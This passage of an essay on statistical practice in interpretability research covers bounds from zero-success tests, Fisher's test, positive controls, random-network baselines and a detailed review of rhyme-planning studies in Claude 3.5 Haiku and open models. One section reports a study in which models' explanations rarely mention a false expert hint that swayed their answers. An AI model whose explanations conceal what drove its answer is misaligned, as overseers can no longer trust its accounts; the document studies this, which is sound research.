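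Quirke lists transfer results for eight prompt-side heads or sets of heads. Five had almost no effect or moved the model in the wrong direction. The other three, including the one for clock times, changed the scores, but the controls changed them about as much.

### Upper bounds after no successes

After a run of n failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) takes these values:

| Successes out of tests | Upper bound on transfer rate |
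|---|---|
| 0/3 | 0.63 |
| 0/5 | 0.45 |
| 0/8 | 0.31 |
| 0/10 | 0.26 |
| 0/50 | 0.06 |

If Quirke's eight failures were independent, they would give an upper bound of 0.31 on the rate of clean transfer. But they come from five cells, and two of the eight are sets of five heads that include a head Quirke also tested alone. Counting each cell once raises the bound to 0.45. Counting by model leaves zero clean transfers out of three, which is compatible with clean transfer in up to 63% of models. Quirke says only that "roughly 8 of 15" cells received the full test and reports detailed results for six, so readers can't calculate a precise bound for cells in general.

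### When a zero counts

In a later experiment, Quirke stated in advance what would make a result of zero informative. Qwen had to solve problems of the form (a ± b) × c. Quirke calculated the average difference in Qwen's activity between problems with a plus and those with a minus, and added it to the activity while Qwen was writing its answer. If this difference controls the operation, Qwen should give the answer for the other sign. It did so in none of 32 trials in either direction.

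A result of zero successes counts as a *bounded negative*, meaning evidence that the success rate lies below a stated limit, only if the experiment passes several validity checks. The model must solve enough problems without any intervention. A check that substitutes the prompt itself must work. The intervention must leave the answer unchanged when it adds activity from the same operation, and it must measurably change the model's output. An experiment that fails any of these checks is not evidence for or against the mechanism.

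The Qwen experiment passed. The exact two-sided interval for 0/32 has an upper limit of 0.109, well below the rate of 0.30 that Quirke had chosen as the effect worth detecting. At a true rate of 0.30, 32 failures in a row would occur in about one in 90,000 such experiments (0.7^32). A second set of problems, (a ± b) + c, also gave 0/32. Quirke's Llama experiment failed the checks before the intervention. Under the rule, it provides no evidence, although a simple tally of failures would have counted it as a replication in a second model.

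These checks show that the intervention had an effect, but not that it could have switched the operation. In one direction of the multiplication problems, it hardly changed the output, and Quirke gives the zero result there less weight. The rule also applies only to the later experiments. The attention-head results, which give the paper its title, came earlier and lack a complete set of intervals or validity checks.

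### One position or all of them

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report one transfer test that failed and another that succeeded. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new word. They replaced some of the model's activity with average activity from prompts for a different task, to see whether the model would switch tasks.

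Replacing the activity at a single position never made the model switch from repeating words to writing them in capitals, in any of its 28 layers. Yet from the fourth layer on, a classifier could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activity at every token of the examples in layer 8, the model switched in 48 of 50 trials. Replacing only the examples' outputs worked in 47 of 50 trials, and replacing only their inputs worked in none.

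Information about the task is spread over about 19 output tokens in the examples. Replacing up to seven of them switched the task at most 1% of the time, and replacing ten did so 10% of the time. The single-position test had no successes in 50 trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.06 on how often that particular intervention works. On its own, this result could be mistaken for precise evidence that the examples do not carry the task. More trials of the same test would lower the bound but provide no evidence about the other positions.

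The contrast between 96% and 0% also compares results from two different layers. The 50 single-position trials were in layer 14, where even replacing every token switched the task only 18% of the time. For layer 8, Cheng and Zhang used ten trials per pair of tasks, so the bound for any one pair is 0.26. They advise readers to treat percentages from ten trials with caution. One reason for caution is that they report the 18% figure as coming from ten trials, which can't produce that rate.

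The 96% also describes a single pair of tasks. Of the 56 pairs they tested, only seven switched at least half the time.

### Comparing two small counts

Suppose a mechanism transfers to all three models from one family and to none of three from another. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, taking the total number of successes as fixed, here three among six models. If the family makes no difference, each of the C(6, 3) = 20 ways to choose the three successful models is equally likely. Only two of them put all the successes in one family, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Because this is the most uneven split possible, two groups of three can never differ significantly at the two-sided 5% level under this test. With four models in each family, the same all-or-none split gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.03.

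For groups of n₁ and n₂ tests with s successes in total, the probability that the first group has a of them is

C(n₁, a) · C(n₂, s − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, s).

The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one.

| First group | Second group | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 0/3 | 0.10 |
| 4/4 | 0/4 | 0.03 |
| 9/10 | 0/10 | 0.0001 |
| 9/10 | 4/10 | 0.06 |
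| 4/10 | 0/10 | 0.09 |
| 9/10 | 8/10 | 1.00 |

A p-value of 1.00 for 9/10 against 8/10 is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't establish that the underlying rates are equal, because the exact confidence interval for 8/10 alone runs from 0.44 to 0.97.

Cheng and Zhang repeated their successful test in four models, with ten trials each. It worked nine times each in Llama-3B and Qwen, six times in the smaller Llama and four times in Gemma. They say the finding replicates in all four models. The data do not show convincingly that the models differ, since even the largest difference, nine against four, gives a p-value of 0.06. But the evidence for Gemma is weak, because four successes in ten would not have been significantly better than a control that failed all ten trials.

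### What one result is worth

Neither an upper bound nor Fisher's test shows how likely it is that a model has the mechanism after a test has failed. That depends on the test's sensitivity β and its false-positive rate α. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the mechanism is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each result multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result if the mechanism is present divided by its probability if the mechanism is absent:

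- *after a success:* β/α
- *after a failure:* (1 − β)/(1 − α)

The table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.05. The last two columns start from a probability of 50%.

| Sensitivity | Success multiplies odds by | Failure multiplies odds by | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.84 | 80% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.53 | 91% | 34% |
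| 0.80 | 16 | 0.21 | 94% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.50 roughly halves the value of a success but makes a failure far less informative. A test that misses half of all real cases can still provide good evidence that a mechanism exists if it rarely gives false positives, but it is a poor way to show that a mechanism is missing.

The same asymmetry affects conclusions about a population. Setting the sensitivity to 1 was the cautious choice in the conjunction analysis of monkeys, but it is the least cautious choice after a run of failures. If there are no false positives, a test succeeds with probability βγ, where β is the sensitivity and γ is the prevalence, so the upper bound on γ is the upper bound on the transfer rate divided by β. Ten failures in ten models limit the prevalence to 0.26 if the test is perfect and to 0.52 if its sensitivity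 is 0.5. If the sensitivity is 0.26 or less, they set no limit.

The ratios for repeated failures can be multiplied only if each test has an independent chance of detecting the mechanism. In that case, three failures with a sensitivity of 0.5 would multiply the odds by 0.53³, or about 0.15. But an intervention in the wrong place fails on every prompt for the same reason. Multiplying the ratios for all 50 of Cheng and Zhang's single-position trials gives about 10⁻¹⁴, which would make it nearly certain that the examples do not carry the task, when in fact they do.

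*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in the field, includes a minimal example of this problem. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Disabling one component never changes the output, because the other still works. Each test therefore has a sensitivity of zero, although both components carry the signal. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, so a different intervention reveals the pathway. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small have a similar effect when researchers disable the regular ones.

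### Positive controls

To measure sensitivity, researchers need *positive controls*, cases where they already know the mechanism is present. The first of Quirke's two controls was a *function vector*, an average pattern of activity from worked examples that can make a model perform a task. Adding it to a prompt that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests on attention heads resembled this second, harder case, because each target prompt already named an operation.

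For the second control, Quirke trained a small transformer to add or subtract modulo 10 depending on a cue. All three seeds learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact form at the cue. In that network, the intervention raised the switching rate from 4% to 94%, while the strongest random control reached 33%. Quirke treats the other two seeds as inconclusive because they had no compact state for the test to find.

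One success in one network gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is that low and the false-positive rate is also 0.05, a failure leaves the odds unchanged, as the first row of the table shows. The control also concerned the network's overall state at one position, whereas the claims about language models concern single heads. Quirke therefore concludes only that the other three kinds of evidence do not establish a transferable role for the heads, not that the heads lack one.

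It takes 59 positive controls without a miss to show that the test's sensitivity is at least 0.95, the level at which a failure would multiply the odds by 0.05. Researchers could produce that many by training small networks repeatedly or by compiling known algorithms into them, as in the synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues tested. The estimate would apply to small networks, though, and the test could be less sensitive in a large model with more backup components.

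### Successes on random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent in interpretability is to analyse a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

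*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to *probes*, simple models that predict something from a network's activity. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. Probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights had similar accuracy, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better. Probes for parts of speech were more accurate on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the words themselves and survived a pass through random layers.

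Some findings do hold up when a trained model is compared with a randomly weighted one. Probes on a Pythia model predicted the coordinates of places from their names, and by the final layers they were significantly more accurate than probes on copies whose layers had random weights.

The test works by counting how many of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

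With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is the chance that the trained network would rank first among the 21 if it were no different from the others. The false-positive rate of a fixed pass mark could still be above 5%. If none of the 20 random networks reaches the mark, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 0.14. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 59 random networks, with none reaching the mark.

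Tests that intervene on a network can have the same problem. A common measure in causal abstraction is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps between inputs that have the same effect in the network as in the simple program that supposedly describes it. Computing it requires a map from the network's activity to the program's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if this map is unrestricted. In experiments that included indirect object identification, random networks reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the maps also worked on new test data.

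If random networks nearly always pass a test, its false-positive rate α is close to 1. Since the true-positive rate β can't exceed 1, a success multiplies the odds by at most 1/α, which is also close to 1. Even eight successes out of eight would provide almost no evidence, and testing on held-out data would not solve this problem. Limiting the map to linear functions can help if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly.

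Tests on random networks do not catch every kind of false positive. By changing the source prompt, Quirke found that the head for clock times in Qwen moved general information about the prompt, which only a trained model has. Cheng and Zhang similarly replaced activity from the other task with random activity, and the model never switched tasks in 20 trials. This gives the same upper bound of 0.14 on the false-positive rate, so a success is guaranteed only to multiply the odds by about seven if the test is perfectly sensitive.

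### Three models, three reasons for failure

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a language model's explanation of its answer uses the information that led to that answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a false hint that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time in two of these models and about 6% of the time in the third.

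A hint may influence an explanation that doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the model's activity that encodes which option the hint named, edited the activity along it, and measured how far the start of the explanation moved towards what the model would have produced with a different hint. The control was another direction, fitted in the same way after scrambling the option labels. The test passed only if the effect was distinguishable from zero and the control reproduced clearly less than half of it.

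| Model | Effect, as a share of actually changing the hint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none detectable | Fails: there is no effect to compare with the control |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01% | Fails: negligible effect, and edits of unequal size |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Fails: scrambled labels reproduce 61% to 76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 0.05% | Passes for one of two kinds of edit, but these edits were about 3 to 12 times larger than the controls' |

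Eftekharizadeh interprets each failure as "not established" for the pathway tested, and never pools the models. Pooling would suit some questions, such as how often another model would pass this criterion. That estimate can count every valid run, whatever the reason for failure. The three failures alone give an upper bound of 0.63 on the pass rate, and including the fourth model's pass raises it to 0.75. Both bounds assume that the models were randomly sampled from some population, which they were not.

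The count doesn't show how many models produce explanations that are unaffected by the hint. Estimating that number requires a separate likelihood ratio for each failure, and the ratios would differ. In Qwen3-1.7B, the hint may have no influence on the explanation, or the edit may have missed the place where the hint acts. In Qwen3-8B, the unequal edits make the comparison unreliable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit changed the explanation, but mostly in a way that did not depend on which option the hint had named. Without positive controls for this kind of edit, nobody can say how much any of the three failures should lower the odds.

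A researcher can reasonably pool failures when the same test, fixed in advance, has passed its validity checks in every model and has a known, similar sensitivity in each. If the sensitivities are known but differ, the researcher can still multiply the separate likelihood ratios for a claim that applies to all the models. Quirke's eight failures meet neither condition, because the inert heads and the heads with broad effects failed in different ways and the sensitivity is unknown for both.

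## Rhyme planning, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to open models

Eftekharizadeh's models failed one test for different reasons, so the failures couldn't be combined into a single count. Successes can be just as hard to combine, as research on how language models write rhymes shows. That research began with a striking result in one model, and later studies reproduced different parts of the result in other models.

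In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers concluded that Claude *plans* its rhymes, selecting a candidate such as "rabbit" before the line begins and then producing words that lead up to it. A model that produces one word at a time could instead *improvise*, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

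Their main tool was a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary network that approximates the model's MLP layers using millions of *features*. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced backwards from the output "rabbit" to the features that contributed to it. These included features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

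### One poem, 25 poems and half of the poems

The evidence has three parts, each with its own sample. The position test used one poem. At each token of the prompt in turn, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word of the couplet only when they did it at the line break. The result clearly shows where these features act in this poem. But the researchers had found the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the same poem, so they didn't test whether the result transfers to other poems.

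The researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is 17.5, the cases can't be the 25 poems counted once each. Most likely the researchers ran each poem once with each word, which would make 35 successes in 50 cases. But they don't give the count, and they may have averaged over several lines per poem.

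With 35 successes in 50 independent cases, the exact interval runs from 0.55 to 0.82. Two injections into the same poem are probably not independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 25 independent cases, and the interval would be about 0.47 to 0.85 for 17 successes or 0.51 to 0.88 for 18. The criterion may also have been looser than described, because one of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

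The injection test measures how often Claude uses a plan that someone else inserted. A model could do that reliably without ever forming a plan of its own, so none of these intervals estimates how often Claude plans.

The third part comes closer to measuring how common planning is. The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that Claude may not always plan. If their search never gave a false positive, the share of poems with a plan is about 0.5 divided by the search's sensitivity, which could be anywhere from half to all of them. The researchers don't say how many poems they examined, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

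### Steering at two positions

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because its weights and transcoder are private. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with a simpler method. For example, they averaged a model's activity over lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average over lines that rhyme with "sick". The difference is a *steering vector*, which they multiplied by 1.5 and added to the activity at a single token of a new line. They computed the vectors from 85 lines for each of ten rhymes and tested them on 20 others.

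Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (the B stands for billions of parameters). It had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large as Gemma 2 9B.

Feature activity in the two models fits this difference. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when there was no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at the line break. With one feature from each model, the comparison can illustrate the difference but not measure it.

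Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a "universal mechanism". Their 23 models come from 12 original networks, mostly as pairs of a base version and an instruction-tuned version. A perfect score gives a lower bound of 0.88 if the 23 models are treated as independent, 0.78 for the 12 networks and 0.47 for the four model families, though none of these was a random sample.

A larger difficulty is that successful steering at the last word of the first line doesn't by itself show planning. An improvising model also uses that word to determine the rhyme sound, so changing the rhyme information there should change the rhyme whether the model plans or not.

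The words in the middle of the second line are better evidence. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete them. If the model had been writing towards a rhyme, the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would explain. Lines written under steering made the new rhyme more likely, by about as much as ordinary lines did for their own rhymes.

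### How far ahead the models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using tools similar to those in the Claude study, which Ameisen had also worked on.

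The largest model does plan over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has features for "accountant" that make it produce "an" instead of "a". The two smallest models always produced "a".

Couplets were harder. The larger models had features for the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features made the models attend to that position and copy the sound. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these rhyme features and strengthened those for another rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. This meets their definition of forward planning.

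They found little backward planning. If the model had adapted its line to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been easier to complete after the adapted line than after the original one, but the success rate was about the same for both. Their automatic search missed some of the relevant features, which could have weakened the steering.

Maar and colleagues found backward planning in model families that included Qwen3. The two results are compatible because the tests left the model with different information. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could get the new rhyme from them whatever words preceded it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, and even a short phrase such as "in the" before "night" could then raise the score above chance.

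The larger Qwen3 models have a few features that promote a word shortly before it appears, and these can produce whole phrases like "in the night". These models may therefore prepare the last few words without planning the line. Anthropic researchers described more extensive planning in Claude. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", including the construction leading up to the new ending.

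### One patch in fourteen models

The studies so far used different interventions on different models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui applied one intervention to fourteen models from three families. They replaced each model's activity at a single token, in all layers at once, with activity from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then used the other prompt's rhyme.

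| Models | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, six sizes from 0.6B to 32B | 1% to 76%, rising with size | 1% to 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B | 37% to 90% | 0% or 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, four sizes from 1B to 70B | 59% to 87% | 0% to 2% |

The last-word patch works as a positive control because it changed the rhyme in most of these models. Steering vectors gave the same pattern of results in the largest model of each family.

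Each percentage is based on 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui treat the pair as the independent unit when they patch one layer at a time. Patching the best layer in Gemma 3 27B moved the rhyme in 63% of lines, with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. All five pairs showed the effect, which gives a lower bound of 0.55 on the share of similar pairs that would show it. For each of the four models where the line-break patch never moved the rhyme, the upper bound on that share is 0.45, based on zero pairs out of five. The models differ greatly on these five pairs, but the pairs can't establish how that difference varies across poems.

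A line break can contain information about the rhyme that the model doesn't use. Linear probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in the largest model of every family, including the two that didn't respond to the patch.

In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads. Patching only the path through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of patching the whole layer.

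### Three claims in one position test

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, returned to the position test itself and repeated it on four small open models. He divides the original result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim is also compatible with improvisation. The second and third are what make the result evidence of planning.

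Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, open transcoder and target rhyme, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. He had no tool for tracing backwards from an output with these transcoders, so he searched for features that directly raise the probability of rhyming words. In each combination, he suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected one for another rhyme, repeating this at every token and at eight strengths.

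All seven combinations had exactly one effective position, which was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before that in the seventh. The lower bound for the first claim is 0.65 if the seven combinations are treated as independent, and 0.47 if only the four models are. None of the seven combinations supports the second claim, because the effective position was never the line break.

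### The 247 pairs and the other 197

Jacopin tested a larger sample of 444 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an injected feature, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin called an effect detectable if its size at the best position was more than ten times the typical level for that pair.

| | Largest effect at final token | Largest effect elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | 247 | 0 | 247 |
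| Not detectable | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| All pairs | 295 | 149 | 444 |

The largest value is at the final token in 66% of pairs before selection and 100% after. The selection is reasonable, since the position of the largest value means little when all the values are noise, and the rule doesn't refer to the final token. It could still have hidden a weak effect at the line break, because an intervention there has to influence the output through several later tokens. This is unlikely to matter much, because no line break in the 444 pairs below the threshold had a value above 3.3 times the typical level.

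The result therefore describes only detectable effects, not all interventions. The 247 out of 247 pairs also don't justify the usual lower bound of 0.99 for models in general, because they come from two models with four prompts each.

Most of the first claim's success also has a simple explanation. The injected features directly promote a word, and at the final token that effect goes straight to the output. Jacopin tested this with random features, measuring how much each one raised the word it promotes most. In 25 of 30 draws, the effect peaked at the final token. Because random features usually pass this test, it can't distinguish planning from improvisation, however many times the chosen features pass it.

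The *size* of the effect did depend on the features. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.003. The intervention changed the text appreciably in only these two of the seven combinations. In the other five, the injected word's probability stayed below 0.01, and in four of those it stayed below one in 100,000.

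Jacopin attributes these differences to the transcoders. Both strong combinations used transcoders from one developer, and the five weak ones used another's. No model was tested with both developers' transcoders, so the difference could also come from the models. Changing the transcoder within Qwen3 0.6B raised the best effect on one rhyme from 5 to 34,000 times the baseline. This shows that transcoders can matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the models.

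For the third claim, Jacopin examined every active feature at the line breaks, again in all seven combinations, with one prompt each. Features that point to the coming rhyme were not noticeably more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma, they made up 0.00% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% at the comparison tokens. This search would not have detected a plan stored in other kinds of features.

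Jacopin says he reproduced the shape of the original figure but not its mechanism. In both studies the curve is flat except for a single peak, but the peak comes before the line begins in Claude and next to the word that the intervention changes in the small models. A tally that recorded only whether the effect was confined to one position would count seven replications of the Claude result.

### Leaving the model a line to write

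Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ran the test with prompts that ended at a line break, which made the model write the whole fourth line. In Gemma, injecting "around" at that line break made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines but hardly changed the rhyme at the end.

Under Jacopin's preregistered criterion, lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 (p = 0.03). This criterion also includes lines that end in "around" itself. Without those, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that chance easily explains.

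Jacopin adds that the effect reverses under stricter criteria. When he excluded every line that contained "around", 17 unsteered lines with the injected rhyme remained, and no steered ones. But steering had put "around" into 703 of the 720 lines, so the exclusion left only 17 steered lines. At the unsteered rate, fewer than one of those would have had the injected rhyme. The recount supports the conclusion that steering did not redirect the rhyme, but not the stronger conclusion that it removed rhymes that would otherwise have occurred.

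The last experiment used no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme in each. He patched the activity at the following line break from one poem into the other, in every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. That line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12.

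That p-value treats the lines as independent, although they come from seven pairs with 180 lines each. But even if all 11 lines had come from a single pair, that pair's rate would be only 6%, so none of the seven pairs showed an effect nearly as large as the one in Gemma 3 27B. Zero out of seven gives an upper bound of 0.35 on the share of similar pairs with a large effect.

Gemma 2 2B also rhymes poorly. It produced the expected rhyme in 28% of the unpatched lines, so even a perfect transfer of the plan might have changed the rhyme in only about that share of lines. The observed rate of 0.9% is far below this ceiling. Patching at the last word of the third line in the same seven pairs would have shown how close a successful intervention gets to the ceiling in this model.

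### Why the models differ

Hanna and Ameisen's results favour model size as the explanation, since planning increased with size in Qwen3. Within Gemma 3, only the largest model responded at the line break. The ability to plan a particular word, and not just a rhyme sound, may also grow with size. When Maar and colleagues steered towards "light" or "night" on one prompt, the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

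Size can't be the whole explanation, however. Gemma 2 9B responded to steering at the line break, while the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B responded to neither steering nor patching there, as far as each was tested. Each family could still have its own size threshold, but for Gemma 3 the only evidence for one is a single model above it.

The choice of tools explains part of Jacopin's result. His search favoured features that act directly on the output, and such features would work best at the final token even in a model that plans. Tool choice doesn't explain the contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the other large models, because Ma and Rui used the same patch on all of them. Two very different methods agree on Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen traced features backwards from the rhyme, much as the Anthropic researchers had done, and found that the model usually goes back to the end of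 the first line when it has to produce the rhyme. Patching the line break in Qwen3 models had almost no effect.

Differences in tools may still explain some of the difference between Claude and the open models. The position test in Claude moved features for particular words, whereas the patches and steering vectors moved whatever information about the rhyme was present. In Gemma 3 27B, that information is available at both the last word and the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only one of them, the model still rhymed well, and only blocking both caused serious harm. The single peak in Claude's position test shows where the planned-word features act, but nobody has run the equivalent blocking test on Claude, so the last word could also carry information about the rhyme.

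Prompts could matter because the small base models in Jacopin's study never rhymed on a bare prompt but did so up to 78% of the time after rhyming examples. Punctuation could also matter because Gemma splits a comma and the following line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them and did not respond at the line break, so the split alone can't be enough to produce a response there.

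Results from open models best support the remaining explanation, that some models have a mechanism others lack, at least for the step that moves the rhyme to the line break. Models without it can still rhyme by attending back to the last word. It is much less certain that the mechanism is specific to Gemma models. In Ma and Rui's study, one of four Gemma models responded and none of the ten others did (Fisher's test, p = 0.29). Adding Gemma 2 9B, which responded to steering, and Gemma 2 2B, which did not respond to Jacopin's patch, makes it two of six against none of ten (p = 0.13).

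### A test that would separate the explanations

Of the models studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku currently has the strongest evidence of planning, but it is the only one that outsiders can't examine. The most useful next experiment would run the same tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. In each model, researchers would patch the last word, the line break and both together on the same new poems, and would also trace features backwards from the rhyme.

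If patching the line break failed in Claude, the original result would depend on the planned-word features and might not reflect how Claude normally finds rhymes. If patching worked in both models but only Claude had planned-word features at the line break, Gemma might be storing a sound where Claude stores a word, or its transcoder might be missing those features. Injecting the activity of a particular word without a transcoder could help distinguish these two explanations.

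To separate the effects of size and family, researchers would run the same patches on several sizes in each family, including models larger than those tested so far. An effect that appeared in every family above some size would favour scale as the explanation, while one confined to a few families would favour architecture or training. With only one training run per size, though, an effect confined to a few families could also be an accident of those runs.

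In every model, the experiment should also record whether the middle of the line changes. Removing the first line and asking the model to complete the second, as Maar and colleagues did, would show whether the model wrote towards the new rhyme or only reached it at the end. The experiment should use many more than five or seven poems, and it should count a failure at the line break only in poems where patching the last word changes the rhyme.
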